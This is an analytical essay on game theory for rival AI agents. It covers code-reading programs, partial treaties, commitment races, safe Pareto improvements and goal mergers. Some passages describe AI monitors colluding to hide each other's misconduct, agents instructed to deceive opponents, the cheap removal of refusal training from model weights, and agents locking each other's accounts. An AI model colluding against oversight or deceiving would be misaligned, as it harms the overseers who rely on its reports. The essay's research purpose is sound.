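A program could instead work out what the other program will do. DiGiovanni and Clifton's program does this by simulation. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses mathematical proof. In the arming game, the paper's program, FairBot, would search for a proof that the other program will stay unarmed against FairBot. It would stay unarmed if it found a proof and arm if it didn't.

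When two FairBots meet, both always stay unarmed, for a reason that Vladimir Slepnev discovered. Each one's choice depends on what it can prove about the other's, which seems to make it equally possible for both to arm.

Let P be the statement that both programs stay unarmed. If P has a proof, each program will find a proof that the other stays unarmed, so both will stay unarmed and P will be true. This argument uses only the two programs' code, so the formal system in which they search for proofs can reproduce it. The system can therefore prove "if P has a proof, then P is true".

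The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that if a system of this kind can prove such a statement about P, it can also prove P. So a proof of P exists, both programs find it, and neither arms.

FairBot is also safe from cheats as long as its formal system proves only true statements, because the system then can't prove that a program will stay unarmed when it will arm. And because FairBot's choice depends on what a program does instead of how its code is written, it can cooperate with versions of itself in other programming languages. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) describes several more programs of this type. One looks for a proof that if it cooperates, the other program will too.

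The outcome depends on which action requires a proof. Two programs that each stay unarmed unless they can prove that the other will arm will both arm, even though this rule sounds more trusting than FairBot's. Löb's theorem still applies when the two actions are swapped, so each program finds a proof that the other will arm.

When the trusting program meets a FairBot, FairBot arms and the trusting program loses everything. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proved this result, which had been an open problem. Swapping "arm" and "stay unarmed" everywhere in either program turns it into the other, so the two must make opposite choices. FairBot never stays unarmed against a program that arms, so FairBot must be the one that arms.

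Real programs can't search for proofs forever. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that two copies of FairBot with a limit on proof length still cooperate if the limit is high enough. Duclaux and colleagues say that even then, the search takes too much computation to be practical. They determine what the programs would do by proving theorems about them, without running the programs.

### Which programs would rivals submit?

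FairBot stays unarmed against a program that never arms, even though FairBot could take everything from it by arming. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a flaw and propose PrudentBot, which stays unarmed only if it can prove both that the other program will stay unarmed against it and that the other program would arm against one that always arms. A program that never arms fails the second condition, so PrudentBot arms against it. The table shows what each program in the left-hand column earns in the arming game against each of the others.

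| | Never arms | Always arms | Exact match | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never arms | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Always arms | 150 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Exact match | 150 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| FairBot | 100 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| PrudentBot | 150 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 |

PrudentBot earns at least as much as "always arms" in every column and more in two of them, so an owner who doesn't know what the rival will submit loses nothing by choosing PrudentBot instead. But if both owners submit "always arms", neither gains by switching, because no program earns more than 50 against it. The arms race therefore remains stable, even though the ability to read code makes unarmed peace stable too.

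Duclaux and colleagues studied how rivals might end up in one or the other. They took eight programs for the Prisoner's Dilemma, including a version of FairBot with a limit on proof length, and worked out how each pair would play. They checked the proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. Most of the 159,000 lines came from AI agents built on Claude models. (Two of the pairings depend on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs, so the researchers repeated the analysis for both possible answers.)

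The equilibria fall into three groups. In the first, both players always cooperate, and each submits the FairBot-like program at least one time in nine. In the second, they cooperate with each other about 61% of the time. In the third, they always defect, as they would if they couldn't read code.

The researchers then simulated populations in which programs that score above average become more common. Every population reached full cooperation. Under the other answer to the unsolved problem, 96% did.

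These results may be too optimistic for the arming game. In the version that Duclaux and colleagues used, a player who cooperates gives up 1 point and the other player gains 3. In the arming game, a player who stays unarmed gives up 50 and the other side gains 100, so restraint does less good relative to what the player gives up. FairBot and PrudentBot would still be stable against themselves, but a population of different programs might settle on them more slowly or not at all.

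### How much each side needs to see

Full access to a rival's code is a demanding requirement, so Duclaux and colleagues also tested partial transparency, where each program receives only a signal about which of the eight programs it faces. Transparency ranges from 0, when the signal reveals nothing, to 1, when it identifies the opponent exactly. Each program also has a level of caution, which is how confident it must be that it faces a suitable partner before it cooperates.

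Cooperation emerged suddenly as transparency increased. With caution at 0.8, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection, but at 0.48 there was also a fully cooperative equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. With caution at 0.5, the transparency threshold for cooperation was 0.14 when the signal reflected the programs' behaviour and 0.07 when it reflected the wording of their code. Programs that required certainty cooperated only under full transparency.

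An agent that insists on seeing everything before it disarms may therefore never disarm, while one that accepts some doubt could disarm after a fairly modest inspection. Unlike FairBot, however, a program that accepts some doubt can lose to a cheat.

Duclaux and colleagues worry mainly about cooperation between AI agents. If developers have AI agents monitor each other, the agents might agree not to report each other's misconduct. The same transparency that helps two armed rivals disarm could help those agents collude.

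### Language models as code readers

Proving things about a program is practical mainly when someone has designed the program to make proofs easy. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, point out that no general method can decide what an arbitrary program will do, and that one neural network can't interpret another's weights. They suggest that agents write their strategies as ordinary source code and use language models to interpret each other's code.

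Earlier attempts to read opponents' code went badly. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received their opponents' source code. The top three programs did not use it and played at random.

Language models do much better. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names, and 84% when they scrambled every name in the code. Models have improved a lot since then, so current ones would probably do at least as well.

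That accuracy would be enough to make staying peaceful the better choice in the arming game, at least if the code isn't written to deceive. Suppose a rival stays unarmed if it judges an agent's program to be peaceful, and judges correctly with probability a. A peaceful agent expects 100a. An agent that arms gets 150 when the rival misjudges its program and 50 when it doesn't, for an average of 150 − 100a. Staying peaceful is better when a is above 0.75. At 88% accuracy, a peaceful agent expects 88 and an armed one 62.

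But cheats would write code meant to mislead. If the rival still recognised peaceful programs 88% of the time, a cheat would come out ahead by fooling the rival more than 38% of the time. The strategies in the test came from a public library and weren't written to deceive, so the test doesn't measure how often a cheat would succeed.

In other experiments by Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, agents running on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play each other. Before each round, each agent could read the program its opponent had used in the previous round. Some agents had instructions to maximise their own payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often but didn't do much better than them.

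In a simulated population playing the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, however, the cooperative and deceptive types were each stable once they had taken over. In a more complicated coin-collecting game, agents that simply maximised their payoff displaced both. Programs used each other's code most in the first round and much less afterwards, when they could respond to the other side's behaviour. Code reading may matter most between rivals with no shared history, or when a single betrayal would be decisive.

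Glass tested nine strategies, each written as a short document in plain English rather than code. In pairs, the strategies took turns controlling a sum of money, which the one in control could share equally or take in full. A language model read both documents and decided which choice the controlling strategy's document implied. The three most successful strategies all made sharing depend on how the other strategy behaved. "Always share" came second to last and "always take" came last. Everyone taking was still an equilibrium, as everyone arming is in the arming game.

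When two strategies both say "share if the other would share with me", sharing and taking are equally consistent with the text. Löb's theorem settles the outcome for FairBot. In Glass's game, the language model interpreting the strategies settled it in favor of sharing. A model more inclined to expect taking could have decided to take without misreading the text. Two other models made the same decisions as the first on 79 and 78 of the 81 pairings, but different or specially trained models used by rivals might not agree.

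Even strategies that favour cooperation can clash. One of the top three took from strategies that always shared, because their generosity rewarded cheats. Another protected those strategies and took from anyone who exploited them, so the two took from each other. Two AI agents that both wanted disarmament could likewise arm against each other if they disagreed about how to treat an agent that never arms.

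Sharing also required little sacrifice in Glass's game. The players valued extra money less the more they had, so a share was worth about five times as much to the player who received it as to the player who gave it. The corresponding ratio in the arming game is two.

### A treaty that binds some of the time

No promise between real agents will be completely reliable. The effect of an unreliable one follows from a small extension of the baseline model, which doesn't come from a published paper. Suppose that the two sides agree to divide the goods equally. Let the binding probability, q, be the chance that this division holds whatever arms each side has. Otherwise it collapses and arms decide who gets the goods, as before. The sides choose their arms without knowing which will happen. Side 1's expected payoff is

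(q/2 + (1 − q) × p1) × (2R − G1 − G2).

An extra unit of arms still makes the pot one unit smaller, but it now improves side 1's share only if the agreement collapses. With equal arms, the gain and the loss balance when

(1 − q) × (m/4G) × (2R − 2G) = 1/2.

Writing k for (1 − q)m, this gives

G = kR/(1 + k).

This is the baseline formula with k in place of m, so an agreement that binds some of the time has the same effect as making the contest less decisive. The formula holds for m up to 1. In much more decisive contests, the rivals may have no stable pair of choices, because a side can do better by giving up its arms and relying on the agreement. The table uses R = 100.

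| Binding probability (q) | Arming by each side, m = 0.5 | Arming by each side, m = 1 | Goods each side expects, m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 33 | 67 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 9 | 91 |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 1 | 99 |

An agreement that holds half the time reduces arming by only a third. The same improvement in reliability reduces arming more when the agreement is already reliable. With m = 1, raising q from 0 to 0.1 reduces each side's arms by less than 3 units, while raising it from 0.9 to 1 reduces them by 9. Rivals with an unreliable agreement may therefore see little reason to improve it, even though a highly reliable one would eliminate nearly all their spending on arms.

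More decisive weapons can cancel the benefit of an agreement. Without an agreement, rivals arm with 33 each if m is 0.5. If m rises to 1 and they sign an agreement that holds half the time, they still arm with 33 each. So if AI agents' research made contests more decisive, they could become much better at making promises and still arm as heavily as before.

### What code can't bind

A program with the instruction "don't arm" controls only the decisions its owner has handed over to it. To rely on the promise, a rival has to believe that the program it read is the one in control, that the other side has no hidden weapons, and that the owner won't overrule the program. If each of these independently has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true, q, is about 0.73. With m = 1, each side then puts 21 units into arms.

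Duclaux and colleagues prove a theorem for the worst case, in which each side can always change what its program does without changing what its rival sees. Reading each other's programs then achieves nothing, and the only stable outcomes in which neither side randomises are those of the original game. In the arming game, that means both sides arm. An owner with a secret weapons factory is in much the same position, because it can arm without changing the program it has shown its rival.

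In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States, as an owner of powerful AI, could reassure other countries that it wouldn't use the technology to destroy their sovereignty. Rivals would need to know that the AI systems they had heard about couldn't or wouldn't help with an attack, and that no other powerful systems existed. To confirm the second point, they might have to track large amounts of computing power across the country to look for secret data centres.

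An inspection can also go out of date. Anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse certain requests, so an owner might need to prove that nobody has altered the model since the inspection. The model might also help build a successor that has made no commitments. Patell and Guest consider requiring each system to refuse to work on a successor unless the successor would keep the same commitments. They warn that nobody knows how to do this reliably, and that it could lock in mistakes or malicious goals because a system built to resist change would be harder for developers to correct.

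A model that refuses to design weapons may still make harmless discoveries in chemistry or engineering that its owner can later turn into weapons. A commitment broad enough to prevent this might also rule out much of the research that makes the model valuable.

Code can bind agents most tightly when both the contested goods and the means of seizing them are software on a computer that neither agent controls. Zhu and colleagues designed a system in which each agent proposes an action and then decides whether to commit to the joint plan. If all the agents commit, the environment carries out the plan and none of them can back out. Agents trained in this system learned to make mutually beneficial commitments without revealing their code.

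The operator of a shared machine could do something similar for agents like the three copies of Claude that locked each other's accounts in Anthropic's experiment. But agents with an operator above them aren't in anarchy, because the operator enforces their agreements as a court would. The baseline model therefore never applied to them. Rival states or companies that each own their data centres have no such operator.

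### Making a broken promise expensive

An owner that can't make cheating impossible might still make it unprofitable. In the arming game, a side that arms while its rival keeps the promise gains 50. To deter it, the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught has to be more than 50. If the rival would catch half of all cheats, the penalty has to be more than 100, and 100 is all the side would get from peace. The temptation is greater when a side can choose any amount of arms, because cheating with a single unit gains it 99. With the same chance of getting caught, the penalty would then have to be about 200.

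A side can't prove its good intentions by spending money. Suppose it destroys 20 of its own goods before the game begins. It then gets 80 if it keeps the peace and 130 if it cheats, so it still gains 50 by cheating. Patell and Guest reach the same conclusion about a country that is about to become far stronger than its rivals. An aggressive country would pay to look peaceful until then, because it has even more to gain than a peaceful one from avoiding an attack.

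Public promises are somewhat better, because breaking one damages a country's reputation. But voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign enemy, and a country strong enough to ignore the rest of the world has less need for a good reputation. Patell and Guest also suggest giving Congress more control over first strikes and writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how AI models should behave. They expect each of these measures to be weak by itself.

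They find more promise in an escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable that a country loses if it breaks its commitment. Their best candidate is AI chips. The United States could keep many of its chips in a country it doesn't control, and the host country could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. Because the United States could use the chips remotely, it would never need to take them back. This avoids the problem of a country that behaves well until it recovers its deposit and then attacks.

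The deposit would have to grow with the prize. If AI made both sides in the arming game ten times richer, the gain from cheating would rise from 50 to 500, and a penalty of 100 would no longer deter cheating. A country with much better weapons might also take its chips back by force. The host could destroy the chips at the first sign of an attack, so the attacker would have to strike its rival and the host at the same moment.

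Another idea, automatic degradation, would build the penalty into machines. For example, a switch could cut the power to a country's main military data centres if it launched a first strike. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran used a similar principle, under which United Nations sanctions would return automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted otherwise. But a rival could fake evidence of an attack and shut down the data centres of a country that had done nothing wrong.

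The other is the active shield, a weapon that can fire only in response to an attack. A country would have to convince its rivals that its weapons had this limit and that it had few others. It would also have to stop anyone from fooling the weapons' sensors. A simpler limit, such as a missile that shuts down when it enters another country's airspace, would be harder to fool. Active shields are still arms that a country would have to pay for. They would make attacks less likely, but they would reduce arming only if rivals felt safe enough to buy fewer weapons.

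Most of Patell and Guest's proposals would let the United States keep its advantage and promise not to use it to endanger other countries' survival. In the extended baseline model, such a promise raises q, because the division of goods no longer depends on who is stronger. The promise could therefore reduce arming without a limit on arms. At m = 1, however, it would have to hold nine times in ten to reduce arming from 50 to 9.

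A promise might prevent a war even if it is only partly reliable. Patell and Guest think a credible promise would be very difficult to make if rivals were certain that the United States would gain overwhelming power and would want to use it against them. Real rivals would probably doubt both points, so less assurance might persuade them not to attack first. The promise also wouldn't have to last forever if they expected to catch up.

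## Could the power to commit make conflict worse?

A program that promises to stay unarmed as long as its rival does is also threatening to arm if the rival arms. With a small change to the code, its owner could instead commit it to demanding most of the goods and starting a war if the rival refuses. Better commitment could therefore reduce arming and still make wars more likely.

### The race to commit first

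*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) considers agents that choose purely by expected consequences. Such an agent will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and will itself give in to threats it believes unless it has a reputation to protect. Each agent therefore gains by binding itself before the other does. In the game of Chicken, where two drivers head straight for each other, the first to throw away the steering wheel wins because the other has to swerve.

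Suppose two equally strong agents dispute 100 goods, half of which would survive a war. A flexible agent accepts anything better than war, and two flexible agents split the goods equally. A bound agent fights unless it gets at least 60. The table gives side 1's expected goods first.

| | Side 2 is flexible | Side 2 is bound to 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Side 1 is flexible | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
| Side 1 is bound to 60 | 60, 40 | 25, 25 |

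If side 2 learns that side 1 is bound, it does best to stay flexible and take 40. But both may bind themselves before either can see what the other has done. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, April 2026) describes a case in which two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource, and only afterwards check what the other did. They then fight over a resource they could have shared.

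An agent that can't see its rival's choice gains by binding itself if it thinks the rival is less than 40% likely to be bound. If each binds itself 40% of the time, neither can do better by changing. War then breaks out 16% of the time, and each expects 46 goods. Higher demands make war more likely. With a demand of 70, each agent binds itself 80% of the time and they fight 64% of the time. With a demand of 75, a flexible agent gets only 25 from a bound one, which is no better than war, so it has nothing to lose by binding itself too.

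More time to think would help both agents choose compatible demands, but if one agent waits, its rival may commit first. Kokotajlo imagines two agents that each decide early to punish bullying but define it slightly differently. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, another standard formula for a fair division.

The formulas usually agree for two rivals who are indifferent to risk, but they can differ if one is cautious. Suppose two agents are dividing 100 goods, the cautious one values x goods at √x, and a fight would leave both with nothing. Nash's formula gives the cautious agent 33 goods, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky formula gives it 38. If the cautious agent has bound itself to accept no less than 38 and the other to accept no less than 67, they will fight because their demands exceed the total by about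 5 goods. Kokotajlo thinks the stakes justify more work on preventing such disasters, though he doesn't think they are the default outcome.

### Why slightly better commitment may be worse

In explaining war, Fearon assumes that rivals will find a peaceful bargain if one exists and they can rely on it. Clifton drops that assumption and adds incompatible commitments to the causes of war. Neither perfect honesty nor perfectly reliable promises would remove this cause, because agents sometimes have to commit before they know what others have committed to.

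In the demand game, more reliable commitment can make war more likely. Suppose that an attempt to commit to a demand of 60 works with probability b, and that a failed attempt leaves the agent flexible. When b is below 0.4, both agents always try, so the chance of war is b², which rises from 1% when b is 0.1 to 16% when b is 0.4. Above 0.4, the agents try less often and the chance of war stays at 16%, at least if both behave alike. The agents can avoid war when one can see the other's commitment in time to give way.

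Promises may become more reliable along with threats. In the extended baseline model, a promise that holds 40% of the time reduces each side's arming from 50 to about 38. A developer who measured only arming would consider the technology a success.

Clifton also makes the stronger claim that partial progress towards perfect commitment and disclosure could worsen the wars that come from private information or unreliable promises, even though perfect commitment and disclosure might end them. For example, partial progress could encourage agents to make threats that they then have to carry out. This claim rests on unpublished modelling by the Center on Long-Term Risk, so the case for it is weaker than the case for incompatible commitments.

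Reliability may matter differently when there are more agents. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* models bargainers who can declare that they will reject any offer below some threshold. Each declaration binds with a given probability. If everyone has to agree, a wasteful outcome is always possible, and an efficient one is possible only when declarations are reliable enough and the bargainers are few enough. Under majority rule, every stable outcome is efficient. A group of AI agents could therefore protect itself from stubborn members by not giving every member a veto.

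### What threats do to arming

A threat to fight is worth little without arms, but an agent that can bind itself may need fewer of them than its victim. In the baseline model with R = 100, m = 1 and s = 0.5, if only side 1 can bind itself to a final offer after both sides arm, it offers side 2 just enough to make war unattractive and keeps the rest. Because both sides expect this, side 1 arms with 22 and side 2 with 44.

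Side 1 ends with 89 goods and side 2 with 44. If they had split the gain from peace equally, each would have armed with 33 and ended with 67. Total arming is the same in both cases. Side 1's threat lets it keep the whole gain from peace, however few arms it has, while side 2 can protect itself only by raising what it would get from war. This calculation assumes that even a lightly armed side could start a war that destroyed half the goods. If that took a larger force, side 1 would have to arm more.

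When both sides can make threats, the risk of a clash raises arming, because a clash destroys goods that the rivals would otherwise share regardless of their arms. Suppose that the rivals' demands clash with probability x, causing a war, and that otherwise they split the gain from peace equally. Each side's arming is then 50/(1.5 − 0.5x), which rises from 33 when clashes never happen to 35 when x is 0.16, and to 50 when war is certain.

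More destructive wars can make threats more profitable. If only a tenth of the 100 goods would survive a war, a bound agent could demand 95 from a flexible one, compared with 75 if half would survive. In *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström (2016) model a challenge as a commitment to start a conflict unless the other side makes a concession, and find that both sides are more willing to issue challenges when conflict is more damaging. In their 2019 version, they conclude that the chance of conflict can rise or fall as conflict becomes more damaging. The prospect of a ruinous war can therefore encourage dangerous demands even though it reduces arming.

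Agents might also race to commit to a level of arms. Possajennikov (2009), in *Commitment in symmetric contests*, proves that committing first brings no gain in a contest over a fixed prize between two equal rivals, at least when the contest isn't too decisive, but that it does with more than two. For three rivals, a prize of 100 and m = 1, each would normally spend 22 on arms and end with 11 after paying for them. If one can visibly commit first, it spends 37.5, the other two cut back to about 19 each, and the leader ends with 12.5. Total spending on arms rises from 67 to 75. If all three commit to 37.5 without seeing each other's choices, each loses about 4 on average.

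### Committing to war before arming

An agent may also want to bind itself to fight no matter what its rival offers. *Problems of Commitment in Arming and War* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2018) analyses two sides that choose between war and settlement before they arm. War destroys some of the contested goods, including a larger share of the loser's because the winner has to seize them by force. A side that expects war therefore has less to gain from winning and buys fewer arms. A side much richer than its rival can gain more from the rival arming less than it loses from the destruction.

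Suppose one side has 140 units of resources and the other has 60, all output can be seized, and half of the loser's goods spoil when the winner takes them. The winner's own goods are undamaged. If the sides settle, they divide the goods in proportion to their chances of winning a war. The table uses the paper's formulas.

| | Richer side arms with | Poorer side arms with | Richer side expects | Poorer side expects |
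|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settlement | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| War | 47 | 38 | 58 | 31 |

The richer side prefers war, even though total arming is lower and both sides lose goods in the fighting. It would still prefer war if the fighting destroyed a further 13% of everything contested. But the preference disappears once both sides have armed, because each would then do better to settle than to fight. The richer side gains only if it can rule out a settlement before its rival chooses how much to arm.

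Garfinkel and Syropoulos suggest that a state could try this by refusing to talk or by putting a hawk in charge of foreign policy. An AI agent could delete its ability to negotiate and let its rival verify the deletion. The poorer side could respond by transferring about 26 of its own 60 units of resources to the richer side before either chooses war or peace. It would then be so poor that it would spend everything it had left on arms whether it expected war or peace, so the threat of war would no longer make it arm less. The richer side would have no reason to prefer war, and the poorer side would expect 48 goods instead of 31.

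Garfinkel and Syropoulos acknowledge that when the goods are divided according to each side's chance of winning, the sides arm more heavily under settlement than they would under other rules. But Schaller and Skaperdas (2019) find that a side may prefer conflict in advance even when the alternative is Nash bargaining, if the two sides are unequal enough. In their model, too, when one side is much stronger, the sides spend less beforehand under conflict than under bargaining.

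### When nobody can see the commitment clearly

A binding threat works only if the victim knows about it. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that the advantage of moving first disappears if the second player has even a slight chance of misreading the first move. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested a game of this kind in which the leader earns 4.80 marks if an aggressive move makes the follower back down, but 3.20 if both play as they would without seeing each other's moves.

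Suppose the follower sees the wrong move 1% of the time. If it is sure that the leader will be aggressive, it will treat any sign of a mild move as an error and back down anyway. The leader can then earn 6.40 by making the mild move, so the follower can't be sure that the leader will be aggressive. If the follower is sure that the leader will be mild, it ignores signs of aggression, and the leader gains nothing by being aggressive. Only this second outcome is stable if neither player chooses at random.

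*Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (van Damme and Hurkens, 1997) shows that the restriction to non-random choices is essential. If players can randomise, the game also has a stable outcome in which the leader keeps nearly all of its advantage when errors are rare. Huck and Müller's players moved towards that outcome. With a 1% error rate, 19 of 20 leaders chose the aggressive move by the fifth round. With a 10% error rate, the number rose from 7 in the first round to 14 in the fifth. So slight noise is unlikely to stop agents with some experience from trying to commit first.

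In the demand game, noise may increase the danger. An agent's best choice is to hold out for 60 whenever its rival will give way, so even if side 2 sees nothing, the outcome where side 1 gets 60 and the outcome where side 2 gets 60 can both be stable. With noise, the side that commits first is no longer sure to win, and the two sides fight if each expects the other to give way.

Inspecting code could restore the first mover's advantage if the inspection is exact and uses no resources, and if the other side reads the code before it binds itself. That would make a clash less likely but give agents more reason to race to commit first. An inspection that uses even a little computing power might not restore the advantage. *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly* (Morgan and Várdy, 2005) proves that committing first has no value in a contest where the second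 player must give up anything, however small, to see the first player's effort. The second player can work out what the first will do, so it gains nothing by looking, and the first player can't influence it by committing.

The advantage survives in their model if the second player can pay a small amount to see how effective the effort was, because effectiveness depends partly on luck and is therefore worth checking. A test of a rival's weapons may therefore make the rival's threats more credible than a list of what it spent on them would. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, also finds a stable outcome that preserves the advantage when the second player can choose how precise an observation to buy. So we can't rely on the cost of inspection alone to stop a race.

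### Could capable agents avoid the trap?

Intelligent agents might see the danger and choose moderate demands. Kokotajlo replies that agents may have to commit before they are wise enough to do this, because each gains by committing early even though all would gain by waiting. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) disputes this time pressure, arguing that an agent that refuses to look at its rival's commitment can think for as long as it likes, and that a threat it hasn't seen can't influence it.

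The essay also proposes softer punishments for overlapping demands. If both agents demand 51% of a pie, each destroys a little of the other's share and both end with 47%. The same rule works much less well for larger overlaps. Two agents that each demanded 55% would end with 35% each, and two that each demanded 60% would end with 20%, less than the 25 goods each would expect from war in the demand game. The author later found a possible flaw in the argument. An agent might still gain by making an exception for rivals that became stubborn without knowing about the exception, and stubbornness would then be advantageous again. The proposal is most useful for agents that can safely put off looking at each other and would make nearly compatible demands anyway.

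Agents could also make their demands conditional, for example by committing to demand 60 unless they find that their rival has made an incompatible commitment. But DiGiovanni points out that a rival who knew about the exception could exploit it by demanding more. In the demand game, an agent that always retreats gets 40 from a bound rival, just as a flexible agent does. Clifton suggests layers of commitments, in which agents whose first demands clash try a second bargaining process, then a third if that fails. This helps only if the prospect of another round doesn't lead them to demand more in the first.

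Commitments that expire quickly are safer. Miettinen and Perea find that when bargainers can make only short-lived, reversible commitments, they agree immediately and the second mover has the advantage. An agent would then have little reason to race to commit first. But if an agent can rewrite itself permanently, its rival has no reason to believe that its commitments will expire unless the agent gives up that ability in a way the rival can check.

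Bargainers may also lose less than expected by giving up the power to make binding promises. In Meirowitz and Ramsay's (2013) model of crisis bargaining, a side that can withdraw an offer after its rival accepts doesn't demand more as a result, and can be better off honouring the agreement. That may help rivals settle a crisis, but it wouldn't stop them from arming beforehand.

### Making threats harmless

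Agents that can't rule out incompatible demands might still be able to make a clash less damaging. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that makes all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. It doesn't require them to agree on what is fair. Caspar Oesterheld proposed an early version, surrogate goals, in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*.

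An agent with a surrogate goal cares about something that doesn't matter to its owner. In Clifton's example, the agent takes a threat to simulate clouds as seriously as a threat against its owner's real values. A threatener will target the surrogate if that is slightly easier or more effective, and carrying out the threat then produces simulated clouds instead of harming what the owner values. The agent gives in as often as before, so the threatener has no reason to object.

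Agents can instead agree to simulate a war and honour its result. Two equally strong agents, each committed to demanding 60 goods, would then each expect 50 goods instead of 25. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study safe Pareto improvements that rest on promises the parties can check afterwards. In one type, the agents play a game with no stakes of its own and promise to act on the result. These agents wouldn't need to read each other's code, but something would still have to make the loser keep its promise.

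This insurance may encourage agents to bind themselves to high demands. If a clash leads only to a simulated war, an agent that binds itself to demanding 60 gets 60 against a flexible rival and 50 against a bound one, compared with 50 and 40 if it stays flexible. Every agent would therefore bind itself, and might demand more than 60. This does no harm if all agents honour the simulated result, but an agent locked into a high demand could end up in a real war with a rival that doesn't honour it.

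DiGiovanni therefore expects rivals to take part only if doing so doesn't lead to higher demands. One possible test is whether an agent demands the same amount from rivals that take part and rivals that refuse. But an agent could pass by demanding 60 from everyone, even if it would have demanded only 50 had it known in advance that its rival would refuse. Researchers haven't settled whether rivals should accept this.

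*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives conditions under which each agent would choose to take part. The paper's method leaves no agent worse off than if it had fully given in to the other's demand, so two agents committed to demanding 60 would each get at least 40. The agents must choose their commitments independently and be able to verify how each other's programs would have responded to different programs. They must also not expect agents that refuse to take part to bargain harder against participants. DiGiovanni is studying whether the result holds without these assumptions, and unpublished work suggests that the independence assumption may not be necessary.

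DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but warns that an early commitment or a developer's rule could make them impossible. For example, a developer might forbid an AI from changing its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could give that approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni also finds that current models mostly reason poorly about these methods, even when given substantial background material, which weakens the argument that capable agents will work everything out in time.

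Even a method that prevented every war could leave the agents heavily armed. A simulated war has to reflect the rivals' real forces, so each side can improve its result by buying more arms. Suppose rivals in the baseline model, with m = 1 and s = 0.5, send 16% of their disputes to a simulated war and settle the rest by splitting the gain from peace equally. Each then buys 37 units of arms, slightly more than the 35 it would buy if those disputes led to real wars. If every dispute goes to a simulated war, each buys 50.

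## Would merging goals end the contest?

Rivals that settle each dispute with a simulated war keep buying arms, because another dispute always follows. Two AI agents might end the series with a goal merger, in which they replace themselves with, or become, one agent that pursues a weighted mix of their goals. If they were the only two agents, the merged agent would have nobody to arm against. But the weights would determine how far each rival's goals are pursued from then on, so both have a strong reason to arm before they agree on the weights.

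### Building a joint successor

Dai (2008) made an early version of the proposal in a mailing-list post, *trade or merge?*, which compares two AIs with two companies that want to cooperate. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some deals because each lacks some of the other's information. Companies that merge avoid some of these problems, but the owners then have to keep managers and staff working in the owners' interest. Two AIs could build a third that maximises a weighted average of their goals, then give it everything they own. They would have to check the new AI only once, while building it. Dai concluded that a whole society of AIs might voluntarily merge into one.

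The blogger Scott Alexander later described a similar deal, which LessWrong's *values handshakes* quotes. One AI wants to turn the universe into paperclips and another wants thumbtacks. If both know that the first would win a war 60% of the time, they can rewrite themselves as one AI that makes paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix. Unlike two AIs that divided the universe, the merged AI could use each resource for whichever product it suited best. It would also present a united front to any third party.

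The usual argument for a weighted sum is a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955 and Mongin (1994) restates in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*. If two agents and their successor all maximise expected utility, and the successor respects any preference the two agents share, then the successor's utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs plus a constant.

A successor that followed another rule could make both of them worse off. For example, a successor that judged each outcome by whichever parent got less would choose 40 goods for each parent over a coin toss that gave the winner 100 and the loser nothing. Both parents would prefer the toss, which gives each of them 50 on average, and a successor that maximised an equally weighted sum would choose it, because 100 is more than 80. Amartya Sen and others objected to Harsanyi's use of the theorem as an argument for utilitarian ethics,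 but that objection matters less to rivals who only want a compromise that wastes nothing.

### Weights are not shares

Alexander's 60–40 mix doesn't follow from 60–40 weights. If a tonne of steel makes as many thumbtacks as it would paperclips, and the successor values a paperclip at 0.6 and a thumbtack at 0.4, it will make only paperclips. It would make a 60–40 mix only in special cases, such as when each original AI values every doubling of its favourite product equally.

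This could lead to much more arming. If each side's weight in the merged goal depended on its arms, and both sides simply wanted as many goods as possible, even a slight lead in arms would decide the whole outcome. In the baseline model, equal rivals put all their resources into arms when a slight lead is that decisive.

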